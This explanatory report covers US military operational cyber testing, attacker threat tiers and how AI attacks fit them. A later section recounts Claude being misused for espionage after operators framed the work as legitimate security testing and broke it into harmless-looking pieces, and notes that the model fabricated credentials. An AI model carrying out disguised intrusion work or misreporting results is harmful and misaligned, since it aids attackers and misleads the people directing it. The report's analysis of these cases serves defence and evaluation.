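# Attacker levels in US military operational cyber tests, and how they fit attacks on machine learning

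## How an operational cyber adversarial assessment works

In an adversarial assessment, a red team attacks a US military system while troops use it to carry out their missions. A red team is a certified group of specialists who imitate an enemy's hackers. The Department of Defense runs these tests on weapons, networks and business software, normally before fielding them. The red team imitates an attacker of a stated capability, which the department grades on a scale of threat levels from nascent to advanced or, in newer guidance from the Joint Staff (the staff of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs), extreme.

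Some military systems now contain machine-learning components, software that engineers trained on examples instead of programming rule by rule. An attacker can deceive such a component, copy it, or corrupt it before anyone uses it. A scale for grading people who break into networks may not grade these attackers sensibly. Judging whether it does requires knowing what happens in a test and what its results consist of.

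### Operational testing and the people who run it

In developmental testing, engineers check a system against its specifications and look for faults while repairs are still cheap. In operational testing, the kinds of soldiers, sailors or clerks who will eventually use the system carry out realistic missions with it, and evaluators from outside the programme judge whether the unit can do its job using the system.

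The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is a Pentagon office that advises the Secretary of Defense directly. Its main legal basis is section 139 of title 10 of the US Code, which also requires it to report every year. DOT&E mostly leaves the operational test agencies to run the tests. These are the Army's Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR), the Air Force's Operational Test and Evaluation Center and the Marine Corps' Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. A Joint Interoperability Test Command works across the services.

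The testing office keeps an oversight list of programmes, mostly the large and expensive ones. An agency that tests a listed programme needs the office's approval for the master plan, which sets out all testing over the programme's life, and for the detailed plan for each operational test. Afterwards the office decides whether the testing was adequate and reaches its own verdict on the system. The agencies and their services have more freedom with programmes that are not on the list.

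A program under oversight can still go without an operational test. DOT&E reported that the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the set of tools and platforms that US Cyber Command uses for its operations, had no operational test as a whole in fiscal year 2025. Some components had limited tests, but too few to judge whether the architecture works in practice. Cyber Command did name a lead operational test agency for it, which is a precondition for better testing.

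The present form of cyber testing goes back to DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014), a memorandum from Michael Gilmore, then the director, to the heads of the test agencies. Gilmore defined the system under test to include operators, maintainers, their training and their tactics as well as hardware and software, so an administrator ignoring an alarm counts as a finding just as a flaw in the code does. In later guidance, DOT&E (2018) also specified the system's surroundings, including the help desk and the support documentation.

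Gilmore's rule on which systems need a test was just as broad. It covers every overseen system that can send or receive digital information, even if data reach the system only on a USB stick. A system with a two-way connection to an outside network, direct or indirect, goes through both a cooperative and an adversarial assessment. For other systems, the agency proposes how much testing is enough and the testing office decides case by case. Gilmore kept the operational test independent of the security accreditation that a military system also needs before it may operate. Accreditation largely checks whether the right controls are in place.

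### The cooperative assessment

Testers begin with the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, in which the programme helps them look for weaknesses. The team reads design documents, inspects equipment, interviews personnel, runs automated scanners and tries to crack passwords. When it finds a weakness, it may use exploitation tools to see whether the weakness gives real access. Gilmore wanted the team to do all this in the system's intended environment, with representative operators and administrators present.

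The 2014 memorandum contains a minimum list of what the team must bring back:

- the state of sixteen security controls from a catalogue of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example whether users hold only the privileges they need, whether logs contain enough to reconstruct an intrusion, and whether administrators install software updates centrally;
- every vulnerability, with a severity code;
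- every technique the team used to break in or gain privileges, with the point it started from, the time it took, its difficulty and whether it worked;
- the number of passwords the team attacked and the number it cracked, with the reason each cracked one was weak.

The programme can use these findings to repair the system before the harder test, and the red team can use them too. A real attacker may study a network for months, while a red team has the system for only a short, expensive period. Gilmore therefore allowed the red team to use as much information as necessary from the cooperative assessment when it has no opportunity to do its own reconnaissance, or when the agency wants to be sure it tries every critical weakness. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because the red team starts with knowledge that an enemy would have had to gather.

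An agency may merge the cooperative assessment with developmental testing if the environment is realistic and the testing office agrees beforehand. Merging them saves money and finds faults earlier, and it makes the distinction between developmental and operational cyber testing less clear at this stage than it is on paper.

### The adversarial assessment

The second phase is the adversarial assessment proper. It tests whether a unit can still do its job under attack, whereas the first phase looks for what is wrong with the system. The National Security Agency must have certified the red team. The test uses representative users, an operational network configuration, and a representative mission that produces the normal flow of traffic. The defenders include local administrators and the higher-level organisations that watch military networks from elsewhere.

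The red team then tries several routes into the system. These must fit the validated threat, a description of the expected enemy that the responsible intelligence body has approved for the programme. Gilmore asked the red team, once inside, to exploit weaknesses fully and to try to cause mission effects, meaning measurable losses in the unit's ability to perform its task. He also asked the agencies to design the test to show how a system's vulnerability varies with the attacker's experience, which is why the design includes a grade of attacker. His memorandum sets no fixed level that every test must reach.

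Observers from the test agency are supposed to watch the users, the defenders and the red team. They need to watch all three because most of the required data are intervals between one party's action and another's.

| Heading in the 2014 memorandum | What the testers record |
|---|---|
| Protect | Each attack activity: starting position, technique, target and aim, difficulty, duration, success or failure |
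| Detect | Time until defenders noticed each intrusion, gain of privileges or exploitation, and what alerted them |
| React | Defenders' actions and whether they worked; time to mitigate each intrusion they had detected; any white cards |
| Restore | Time to regain mission capability after each loss, and the steps taken; any white cards |
| Mission effects | Reduction in quantitative measures of the unit's performance or, failing that, an expert rating of minor, major or severe |

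Suppose a red team takes over an administrator's account in a supply system at 10:00. Defenders notice at 13:00 and lock the account at 13:20, so detection took three hours and mitigation took twenty minutes. If the unit normally fills 200 requests a day and fills 120 on the day of the attack, the mission effect is a 40 per cent reduction in requests filled. The defenders may have caused some of that loss themselves, for instance by disconnecting a server to contain the intrusion, so the observers' notes on what each side did matter as much as the total.

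Gilmore wanted evaluators to measure mission effects in the units they already use for the system, such as a radar's detection range or a command post's time to issue an order. For systems that handle money, evaluators must also consider fraud. Where direct measurement would be unsafe or would disrupt real operations, the agency proposes another method and brings in subject-matter experts to estimate the effect. An expert estimate is weaker evidence than a direct measurement, such as a count of unfilled requests, so a reader of a test report should check which of the two a "severe" rating is based on.

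### White cards

When testers cannot carry out an attack on a live military system, they use a white card, a simulated event that replaces a real attack step. For example, a controller might declare that the red team now holds an administrator's account, and the test continues from there.

The 2014 memorandum gives two reasons to use a white card. The system may be too fragile, or too important to current operations, for the red team to complete an exploitation. Or the red team may have failed to get in, and the agency still wants to see how the defenders would handle an intruder. Gilmore said agencies should use white cards only when necessary, and he had testers log each card with the time of issue.

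If the red team had a working exploit but held back for safety, the white card represents something that would probably have happened. If the red team could not get in, the card represents something the team could not do in the time it had. In both cases the test still yields real data on how defenders reacted and how quickly the unit recovered, but the card gives no evidence of how hard the system is to enter. The memorandum accordingly includes white cards only under "react" and "restore".

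With the testing office's approval, agencies may also host the attack in a simulation or on a cyber range, a closed network built for the purpose. The *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025) from the Navy's OPTEVFOR allows simulated or other non-operational equipment only after the test team has exhausted every way of testing in the operational environment.

### How an agency settles the size of a test

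According to the same Navy handbook, OPTEVFOR has its own NSA-certified red team, under a cyber division that supports every test the command runs. A programme that has never had an operational cyber test gets a full one. For a programme that has, the staff ask whether it has changed the system to correct the faults found last time, whether any change has opened a new route of attack, and whether new threats have appeared. If the answer to all three is no, a new test may be unnecessary, and an earlier verdict of "Not Cyber Survivable" stands.

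What the red team can show also depends on whether it can attack from a distance, whether it may attack other systems that connect to the one under test or only observe effects on them, and whether anyone wants it to forge or replay messages in the system's own format. For software that changes constantly, the handbook advises running a full test on the first version that reaches the fleet and sizing later tests by how much the system and the threat have changed. Discussion exercises, in which staff talk through possible attacks, can reduce the scope of a test, but OPTEVFOR does not count them as operational tests or accept them in place of one.

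The Navy also sorts its results under its own headings of prevent, mitigate, recover and adapt. "Prevent" roughly matches Gilmore's "protect", "mitigate" covers both detection and response, and "recover" is his "restore". "Adapt" is a system's ability to keep up with changing threats over time. The Navy's cyber division does not expect this heading to affect how it runs tests, which is reasonable because a test of a few weeks can hardly measure adaptation over years.

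### The governing documents and their status

The rules for cyber testing have changed names and responsible offices several times since 2014, but the two assessments have survived each change. Gilmore's memorandum of August 2014 replaced earlier guidance built on a "six-step" process. In April 2018, DOT&E replaced that memorandum with a second one under the same title, *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2018). It kept the two assessments and added material from other sources, including the Joint Staff's guide to cyber survivability, the manual on certifying red teams, and a separate procedure for testing whether an attacker could steal money through a system.

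Douglas Schmidt, then the director, cancelled the 2018 memorandum on 9 December 2024 through DoD Manual 5000.99, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024). A companion document issued the same day, DoD Instruction 5000.98 (Department of Defense (2024)), sets the general policy on operational testing. The manual covers much more than the memorandum did. It treats cyber attack as one of the threats a system must survive, alongside missiles, jamming, and chemical or nuclear weapons, and it requires test agencies to use trained operators, including cyber defenders, in realistic conditions. Under its schedule of test activities, programmes repeat cooperative testing for each acquisition decision, but whether they repeat adversarial tests depends on their acquisition pathway, the set of purchasing rules they follow.

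The manual covers every kind of threat and has little room for the details of cyber tests, so the testing office put those in the *Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook* of February 2025. The guidebook has checklists for test plans and lists the data that each assessment must yield. OPTEVFOR describes it as interim guidance until the developmental and operational testing offices issue joint guidance.

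That joint guidance has taken years to produce. In June 2023, staff from both offices were already presenting a common scheme for cyber testing at a webinar hosted by CSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre on cybersecurity. The developmental half, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (DoW Manual 5000.103, 2026), took effect on 25 February 2026. It had been expected around spring 2024, according to a webinar notice from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. In July 2025 Standard (2025), a deputy director in the developmental testing office, was still presenting it under a placeholder number, 5000.UY.

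The new manual governs what happens before the adversarial assessment. Testers in a developmental event may use an enemy's techniques, but they work with the programme in cycles of testing, fixing and retesting. The manual states explicitly that developmental testing does not replace operational testing. The department's 2020 guidebook used an older six-phase model, which the Navy handbook still describes. Phases one to four were developmental, phase five was the cooperative assessment and phase six was the adversarial assessment. DAU's notice announced the end of those six phases, so the phase numbers in older test plans are best treated as historical.

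The interim guidebook is probably still in force, though the evidence is thin. The joint guidance does not appear in DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry dates from April 2026, but the log also lacks the February 2026 manual, so a missing entry is weak evidence. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, Carroll Quade, who was performing the duties of director, wrote that the office and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals, which may well include replacing the guidebook. An instruction of July 2026 (Department of War (2026)) covers the testing of the department's own cyber weapons and related tools, so it is not the joint guidance.

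The "War" in the newest titles refers to the Department of Defense. President Trump gave it a second title, Department of War, by executive order in September 2025, but its name in statute did not change. Official papers now use both names. The 2026 manual has "DoW" in its own number but cites "DoDI 5000.89", while the department's web page *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* lists the same instruction as "DoWI 5000.89".

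### Machine-learning terms

Most of these documents treat software as something people write and attackers break into. The 2024 manual does list "AI-based threats" among the dangers a system may face, which, read plainly, means enemies who use artificial intelligence. It leaves guidance on testing the Department of Defense's own AI to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also covers developmental testing.

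A machine-learning model is a function y = f(x; w), where x is an input, such as a photograph from a drone, and y is the output, such as the label "truck". The adjustable numbers w are the model's weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Engineers find the weights by training. They collect training data, a set of examples x₁, x₂, … with the right answers attached, and run an optimisation program that adjusts w step by step until the model's errors on those examples are small. Inference is the later use of the finished model, with its weights fixed, to compute y for a new x.

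Attackers differ in how much of the model f they can see. An attacker with full knowledge, which researchers call white-box access, has the weights and structure of f and can calculate exactly how a small change in any part of x would change the output. (The term has no connection with white cards.) An attacker with only query access, or black-box access, can submit inputs and see the outputs, but has to infer the rest. Some systems return a full set of scores, others return one label, and a model inside a weapon may return nothing an outsider can observe except what the weapon does. An attacker without the weights may also train or obtain a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, and work on that with white-box access.

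Three attacks on models matter most for the threat scale, and the notation separates them neatly:

- Evasion alters the input x at inference so that the model misreads it, for example by means of a pattern on a vehicle's roof.
- Poisoning corrupts the training data, or the model itself before use, so that the weights w contain a flaw of the attacker's choosing.
- Extraction copies the model, either by stealing the file that holds w or by sending enough queries to build a close imitation of f.

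## What the threat levels mean, from nascent to extreme

The five threat levels come from the staff who review requirements for new weapons, who began the work after a complaint from testers. In 2015 DOT&E's annual report described the same serious vulnerabilities in almost every system it had tested, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the Joint Staff to improve the department's requirements for its suppliers. According to the Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022), the requirements documents were at fault. They only required programmes to comply with enough security rules to win accreditation, and set no binding level of cyber performance for the weapon itself.

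The remedy was the cyber survivability endorsement, a Joint Staff review of the requirements for new joint systems. The sponsor, the office that asks for a system, must name the kind of attacker the system has to withstand. The Joint Staff grades attackers in adversary threat tiers, numbered 1 to 5. The sponsor weighs the tier together with the system's mission, its dependence on networks and the harm a compromise would do. The Joint Staff reviewed more than 340 requirements documents, covering over 200 systems, between the first edition of its guide in January 2017 and the third in July 2022. The testing office has its own rules about which level a test must reach.

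### The five levels

Steve Pitcher, the Joint Staff's senior analyst on the subject, presented the full wording of the levels at a briefing in April 2023. *DoD's Cyber Survivability Endorsement* (Pitcher, 2023) describes each attacker by what it can do and, at the top two levels, gives real groups as examples. It includes no budgets, head counts or scores, so readers mostly have to infer an attacker's resources from the operations described, except at the moderate level, where resources are mentioned explicitly.

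A nascent attacker has little or no organised cyber capability and knows only what is openly available about a network's underlying systems. It is willing to exploit known vulnerabilities, which are flaws that somebody has already reported and that usually have a fix. It needs almost no money and targets whatever systems are reachable and unpatched. The typical example is a script kiddie, an amateur who runs code that other people wrote.

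A limited attacker has some advanced technique and does a little strategic planning. It uses both public and customised tools, and it can exploit known vulnerabilities as well as unknown ones, which the manufacturer has not yet discovered and so has not fixed. Its targets are still easy. They are accessible, unencrypted networks running common operating systems, and the attacker may spy on them or damage them. Pitcher named no example, but a small criminal crew or an activist group with one competent programmer fits the description.

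The moderate attacker is much stronger than the name suggests. Pitcher described sophisticated, persistent and well-resourced adversaries "at nation-state level". They write or use customised malware (malicious software), hide what they implant, and obtain some of the tools of the two levels above. They collect intelligence widely and get into more isolated networks. In some cases they produce limited effects on the networks behind critical defence infrastructure. He probably had in mind an actor like a medium-sized country's intelligence service.

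An advanced attacker runs long, complex operations and combines several sources of intelligence to get into high-value networks. Pitcher's examples are the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, whose hackers are known as APT-28, and the Chinese group APT-41. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", and analysts number the groups they follow.) Once inside, these attackers use well-known techniques to move from machine to machine, evade defences and gather more information. They also guess passwords for cloud services on a huge scale, spreading the attempts over many anonymous computers. They build up detailed technical knowledge of the target to do more damage.

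Pitcher's example of an extreme attacker is the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, also called APT-29. It gets in using techniques that range from crude to sophisticated, then concentrates on staying hidden, using custom tools, stolen accounts and faulty system settings to make its activity look like ordinary traffic. It can deny, degrade, deceive, disrupt or destroy a mission capability. It has also reached victims through cloud services and through their suppliers. In the SolarWinds operation, which became public in 2020, the attackers hid malicious code in widely used network management software, which several government agencies installed.

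The top two levels differ more in stealth than in technical skill. The GRU's mass password-guessing is noisy enough that a competent defender has a fair chance of seeing it, while the SVR's intrusions are hard to distinguish from an administrator's normal work. Stealth matters in an adversarial assessment because the test measures how long defenders take to notice an intrusion. A highly skilled red team that makes a lot of noise is imitating level 4 at best.

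The Joint Staff noted that each nation it lists is only one example of a capability level, and told sponsors to check with their intelligence representative which level their expected enemy has reached. The lowest levels are less distinct from each other. In the model paragraphs that sponsors copy into their requirements, the Joint Staff placed both nascent and limited attackers in a "limited cyber-contested environment" and recommended overlapping sets of protections against them.

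### Where the labels came from, and why four became five

The first edition had four levels, from nascent to advanced. *New DoD Approach on the Cyber Survivability of Weapon Systems*, a later briefing by Davidson, Pitcher and Correia, explains where they came from. Many threat models were in circulation, and the Joint Staff worked with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence to win support for declassifying one standard four-tier version.

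Nothing in the briefing supports the idea that the scale originated in the DIA's threat assessments. Davidson and his co-authors complained that threat assessment reports "need to include a consistent capability taxonomy", which suggests that the analysts writing them were not yet using the labels consistently.

The next public version is in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, published in October 2018 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress. The report gives four short definitions and cites an analysis of Department of Defense information as their source. In 2022 the Joint Staff listed the GAO report among the sources for its own tiers, so the department seems to have cited a version of its own model as an outside reference. This does not undermine the definitions, but the GAO report is not independent confirmation of them.

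The threat levels kept the same names between editions, but their definitions changed to describe stronger attackers. In the early briefing and in GAO's version, a limited attacker had only publicly available tools. By 2022 it also had customised tools and could exploit unknown vulnerabilities. The moderate attacker in the early briefing used customised malware and could cause short-lived effects on critical infrastructure, but the briefing didn't mention whether it was a state. In the 2022 wording it had a state's resources and access to some top-level tools. A "limited" attacker promised by a tester in 2018 was therefore weaker than one promised in 2023, so anyone comparing old and new reports needs to know which wording each team used.

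Version 3.0 added the fifth level. According to the summary of changes, the Joint Staff expanded the tiers to match the nation-specific capabilities and countermeasures in unclassified 2021 advisories from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of Justice. Pitcher's slides link to four of these advisories. Two concern the SVR, one covers the GRU's worldwide password-guessing campaign, and one covers the techniques of Chinese state hackers. The definitions of the top two levels follow them closely, and the "brute force" passage at level 4 is clearly a summary of the GRU advisory.

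The advisories also let the Joint Staff name adversaries openly. "We can now say Russia; before, we had to wink," Pitcher told SIGNAL, a magazine for the military communications community. He wanted an unclassified description of the enemy because a sponsor writes the first requirements document before the intelligence community has produced a formal threat report for the system, and without a description the sponsor has little to justify spending on protection. Pitcher wanted the description updated every year, with a classified supplement on matters such as unknown vulnerabilities, supply chains and the enemy's intent.

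A drawback of this method is that levels 4 and 5 describe only what investigators had caught the GRU and the SVR doing by 2021. The unclassified wording omits any technique that nobody had caught or that no agency had described in public, and attacks on machine-learning models are not in it.

### The Defense Science Board's six tiers and the NIST scale

Other bodies have graded attackers on different principles. The clearest principle is in the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, the 2013 report of a task force of outside experts who advised the Pentagon. The task force asked how an attacker relates to vulnerabilities. Some attackers exploit known flaws, often with code from other people. More capable ones discover flaws that nobody else has found. The most capable create flaws in systems that were sound before. The task force divided each of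 these classes in two, which gives six tiers:

- Tier I attackers rely on others for the malicious code, the means of delivery and the plan.
- Tier II attackers are more experienced and build their own tools from publicly known vulnerabilities.
- Tier III attackers find and use unknown malicious code, and steal personal and corporate data in order to sell it to other criminals.
- Tier IV attackers are organised, well-funded professional teams, criminal or state, that discover new vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them.
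- Tier V attackers are states that plant vulnerabilities in commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery.
- Tier VI attackers are states that combine hacking with all their other military and intelligence means, and do it at scale.

An email from a stranger that carries malicious code is a Tier I attack, and the same email made to look as if it came from a colleague is Tier II. The board's best example of the top class is a set of sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters, each with a hidden Soviet device inside, that reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. The device looked like an ordinary support bar and transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. Even after a friendly intelligence service tipped the Americans off, about 25 NSA engineers had to work six days a week with X-ray equipment to find it.

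The board conceded that almost any target might fall to such methods given enough time. Tier VI attackers stand out because they have the money, people and equipment to run many operations of this kind at once. The board also thought that protecting every military system against the most advanced attackers was neither feasible nor affordable, so the grading matters for deciding which systems get the expensive protection.

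The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a more abstract approach in its guide to risk assessments, grading capability by expertise, resources, and opportunities to support successful attacks. A very low adversary has very little of each. A moderate one has moderate amounts and can support multiple successful attacks. A very high one is very sophisticated and well-resourced and can sustain continuous, coordinated attacks. NIST also scored the levels from 0 to 100 in uneven bands, with "moderate" running from 21 to 79, more than half the scale, and "very high" starting at 96.

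Unlike the Joint Staff, NIST scored intent and targeting in separate tables. The intent table runs from people who deface things without caring whether anyone notices to people who want to destroy a core mission. The targeting table runs from attackers with no particular victim to those who study one organisation's key employees and suppliers. An attacker can therefore be highly capable but have little interest in you, or the reverse. The Joint Staff included some of this in its single rating, for instance by describing the moderate attacker as "persistent" and the nascent one as "willing".

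The table matches the three scales by their wording. It is a rough fit, and reasonable people could move a row by one step.

| Threat level (2022) | Nearest tier (2013) | Nearest NIST capability | Agreement and disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nascent | I | Very low | All three put the least capable attackers at the bottom; only the board defines them by their reliance on other people's code |
| Limited | II, with part of III | Low | The Joint Staff includes unknown vulnerabilities here; the board keeps them for Tier III and above |
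| Moderate | III to IV, with some tools from V | High | Same word as NIST's middle band but a much stronger attacker; the board allows criminals at this strength, the Joint Staff describes only "nation-state level" |
| Advanced | IV, with the combined intelligence sources of VI | High to very high | The board treats combining hacking with other intelligence work as the summit; the Joint Staff puts it one step below |
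| Extreme | V, or VI if it works at scale | Very high | The board and the Joint Staff both put supply-chain attacks near the top; only the board mentions spies, bribery and altered hardware |

The scales agree most at their lowest and highest levels. In the middle, they use the same words with different meanings, and "moderate" is the most misleading. A manager who knows NIST's scale and hears that a weapon faces a moderate threat will picture an attacker with average resources.

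"Advanced" is similarly confusing. It is the top level of a five-level scale from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. MITRE's typical advanced attacker is a nation's military that wants to cripple or destroy an organisation's ability to carry out its mission. The typical attacker one level lower is a professional intelligence service that wants specific, valuable information. Taken literally, the scale would put the SVR's spying below a military sabotage campaign, whereas the Joint Staff, which gives great weight to stealth, ranked the SVR above all other attackers.

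### A criminal group that buys an unknown exploit

Suppose a gang that has never written an exploit (code that uses a flaw to gain access) buys one from a broker, and it works against an unknown flaw in a remote-access product.

The gang is limited under the Joint Staff's wording, because that level already includes exploiting unknown vulnerabilities and a purchase does not give the gang a state's resources or persistence. The gang's level was less clear under the 2018 wording, because none of the four definitions mentioned unknown vulnerabilities. An assessor might well have rated the gang moderate because of its tools.

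The gang could get two different grades under the Defense Science Board's tiers. It relies on someone else's code, which puts it in Tier I, but it also uses an unpublished flaw, which the board associates with Tier III and above. The grades conflict because the tiers combine who did the work with how good the work is. For most attackers in 2013 these probably went together, though the board noted that low-tier actors can use very sophisticated tools "developed and exposed by others".

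NIST's ingredients suggest a better way to settle the case. The gang has some money and little expertise, and the exploit gives it a good opportunity until the flaw is repaired. Its level therefore depends on what it does the day after the manufacturer issues the repair. If it has to wait until it can afford another exploit, it is a limited attacker. If it has already used the first one to gather accounts, install hidden access and study its victims, it has begun to behave like a moderate attacker, regardless of what code it wrote itself.

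### A small state that rents commercial spyware

Some companies sell governments a complete service for breaking into phones. The vendor finds the flaws and maintains the software, and the customer chooses whom to spy on. Suppose a small state with no hackers of its own buys this service.

Moderate is the natural grade for a state that buys its tools. The Joint Staff says a moderate attacker can "acquire access to some ATT-4/ATT-5 tools", meaning the tools of the top two tiers, and the state is also persistent and better resourced than a gang. The Defense Science Board anticipated a similar case in reverse, where states may use non-state groups as proxies and so give a middling group capabilities that belong to a higher tier.

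The rented capability is narrow. It may give the state access to everything on an officer's phone but no access to a ship's fire-control network, for which the vendor has no product. The same government might be a moderate attacker against people but a nascent one against weapons. The Joint Staff's scale gives each actor one grade, but a test always concerns one system, so the sponsor needs the actor's grade against that system.

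The grade also doesn't show how dependent the state is on what it bought. If the vendor cancels the contract or a phone manufacturer fixes the flaws, the state returns to its original level, because its own people have learned little. A sensible assessor would write "moderate, by purchase, against mobile phones" and add what the state could do if it used the phones to steal passwords for other systems.

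### A novice with a capable AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next without waiting for a person. A novice who directs one relies on the agent's skill instead of bought code, and the agent adapts its attack to the target.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early account of such an attack, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude to target about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. They presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing and broke it into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions in each intrusion.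 The model also made things up, such as passwords that did not work.

These are the company's figures for its own product. Even if they are accurate, they are weak evidence about novices, because the people in charge worked for a state and presumably knew what to ask for and how to recognise a false report. The campaign does suggest that an experienced group can attack more targets with fewer people.

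The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, provides better evidence on what an agent can do by itself. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent tries to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the range as having four subnetworks and about 20 machines. The agent starts without credentials and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move through the network and reach a protected database. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

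No model had finished the range before Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the institute reported on in April 2026. According to AISI, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By the end of the month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), which added that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

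In May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed six of ten runs. It was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If each attempt is independent, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, and six in ten with a rate between about 26 and 88 per cent. So the difference between GPT-5.5's two and three successes is too small to be meaningful, and Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be partly luck. The change from no completed runs by any model to several by two companies' models is much harder to attribute to chance.

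The success rate also understates the danger on undefended networks, where an agent can retry freely. An agent that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts succeeds at least once in five attempts with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The institute's networks had no defenders, so retrying took only computing time. On a defended network, each failed attempt could alert somebody, and a few failures may be enough to lock the attacker out for good.

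That is the main reason for caution in translating these results into threat levels. AISI described its ranges as small, undefended enterprise networks in which the attacker has already gained initial access. The agents showed that they can move through a network and steal credentials, which resembles the Joint Staff's description of what an advanced attacker does after getting in. They did not have to hide, and the ability to hide defines the extreme level. "The Last Ones" was an office network, without the unusual hardware and message formats of a weapon system. "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, comes closer to one.

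A person whose only skill is operating such an agent no longer fits the nascent definition. That level is defined by ignorance of how the network works, but the agent learns this as it goes, and it chains together techniques the novice could not name. Limited is the cautious rating. A higher one is defensible for small, unmonitored networks if the novice has already found a way in and has access to a model that will not refuse the work. The evidence does not support a rating of advanced, because it does not show an agent gathering intelligence from several sources for months or staying hidden from people who are looking for it.

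These results are from the spring of 2026 and are best read as a lower limit. AISI also cited measurements in which the length of the software tasks models can complete doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024. At that pace, definitions based on 2021 advisories go out of date quickly.

### Whether skill, money and level still move together

The Defense Science Board drew its tiers as a pyramid. Higher tiers cost more to join and had fewer members, so an attacker's budget, skill and rank rose together. This pattern was weaker only in the lowest tiers because, according to the board's report, ready-made attack kits costing between $40 and $4,000 let almost anyone exploit a known flaw that the owner had not repaired.

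Exploit brokers and spyware vendors extended the same trade to higher levels, letting money replace skill that had been essential there. AI agents go a step further because they can adapt to each new target. The Decoder reported the institute's finding that agents performed better on the range the more computing they used, with no levelling off even for the best models. The institute let some runs use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers measure and charge for a model's use. To a degree, then, a novice can buy more skill by letting the agent run longer.

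The Defense Science Board also pointed out that strong attackers use the simplest method that will do the job, and that they hide in the mass of low-level activity to avoid exposing their best techniques. An intrusion through a weak password may be the work of a teenager or of the SVR. Inferring an attacker's level from an observed technique was already unreliable before AI agents, and agents have made it less reliable.

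Some capabilities still seem to require an institution. Altering hardware in a factory or bribing a technician takes people in the right places, and years of patience and deep knowledge of one military system are hard to rent. It is less clear that scale requires an institution. The board treated running many operations at once as the mark of a Tier VI state, but the group in Anthropic's account went after about thirty organisations with a handful of human decisions in each. Graders would now do well to record separately what an attacker knows about the target, what it can buy or borrow, how long it can keep going and whether it can stay hidden.

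The loosening matters most at the bottom of the scale. Pitcher expected most joint requirements to fall in the top three levels, where the assumed enemy already has more than these agents have shown. But the Joint Staff also gave the example of an organisational support system (a class that includes finance and health systems) with a high dependence on networks, a low mission rating and a nascent attacker. It thought off-the-shelf products and good practice could be enough for such a system. Its model text for the same category had sponsors acknowledge that the threat "will increase and may eventually gain access to even greater capabilities". Nascent attackers have probably gained that access already.

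## Which threat level the testing office requires

Since 2018 the testing office has told testers to plan for an advanced attacker in the operational test of every system it oversees. The Joint Staff rates the expected attacker separately for each system, but testers don't adopt that rating. For example, a finance system whose sponsor expects only a nascent attacker is still tested against an advanced one.

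### The history of the rule

DOT&E had not settled on a threat level in 2014. An agency that followed Gilmore's memorandum closely would have needed to portray several attackers, or at least produce results that evaluators could break down by type of attacker. The memorandum did not prohibit an agency from portraying a weak attacker if the intelligence reports on a system described a weak enemy.

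The rule came four years later, in DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OT&E* (May 2018), which gives paragraph-by-paragraph advice on writing a master plan. The entry on threats has one sentence on the level: "An advanced cyber threat is appropriate for all systems." DOT&E gave no reasons and did not define "advanced". The Joint Staff's scale still ended at advanced, so most planners would have taken the word to mean the highest level of attacker.

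The sentence uses the mild word "appropriate" and, read strictly, is about how planners should describe the enemy. In practice it works as a rule, because the office approves the master plan of every programme it oversees, and the red team portrays the enemy described in that plan. A planner who wrote "moderate" would have needed approval from the office that had just published the opposite advice.

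Later guidance kept the rule. DOT&E's *Guidance Archive* lists the office's guidebook on master plans among the companion guides to a general testing guidebook of August 2022. Schmidt cancelled the 2018 memorandum that the planning advice was written to explain, but a footnote in the February 2025 guidebook repeats the rule. In October 2025 OPTEVFOR still listed that guidebook among the policies it works under.

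A footnote in an interim guidebook is weak support for the rule, and the joint guidance could change it. In the scheme that CSIAC hosted in 2023, staff from the two testing offices used "threat characterizations", along with studies of a programme's missions and its exposure to attack, to decide which tests matter most. That scheme would fit either a single level for all programmes or a separate level for each.

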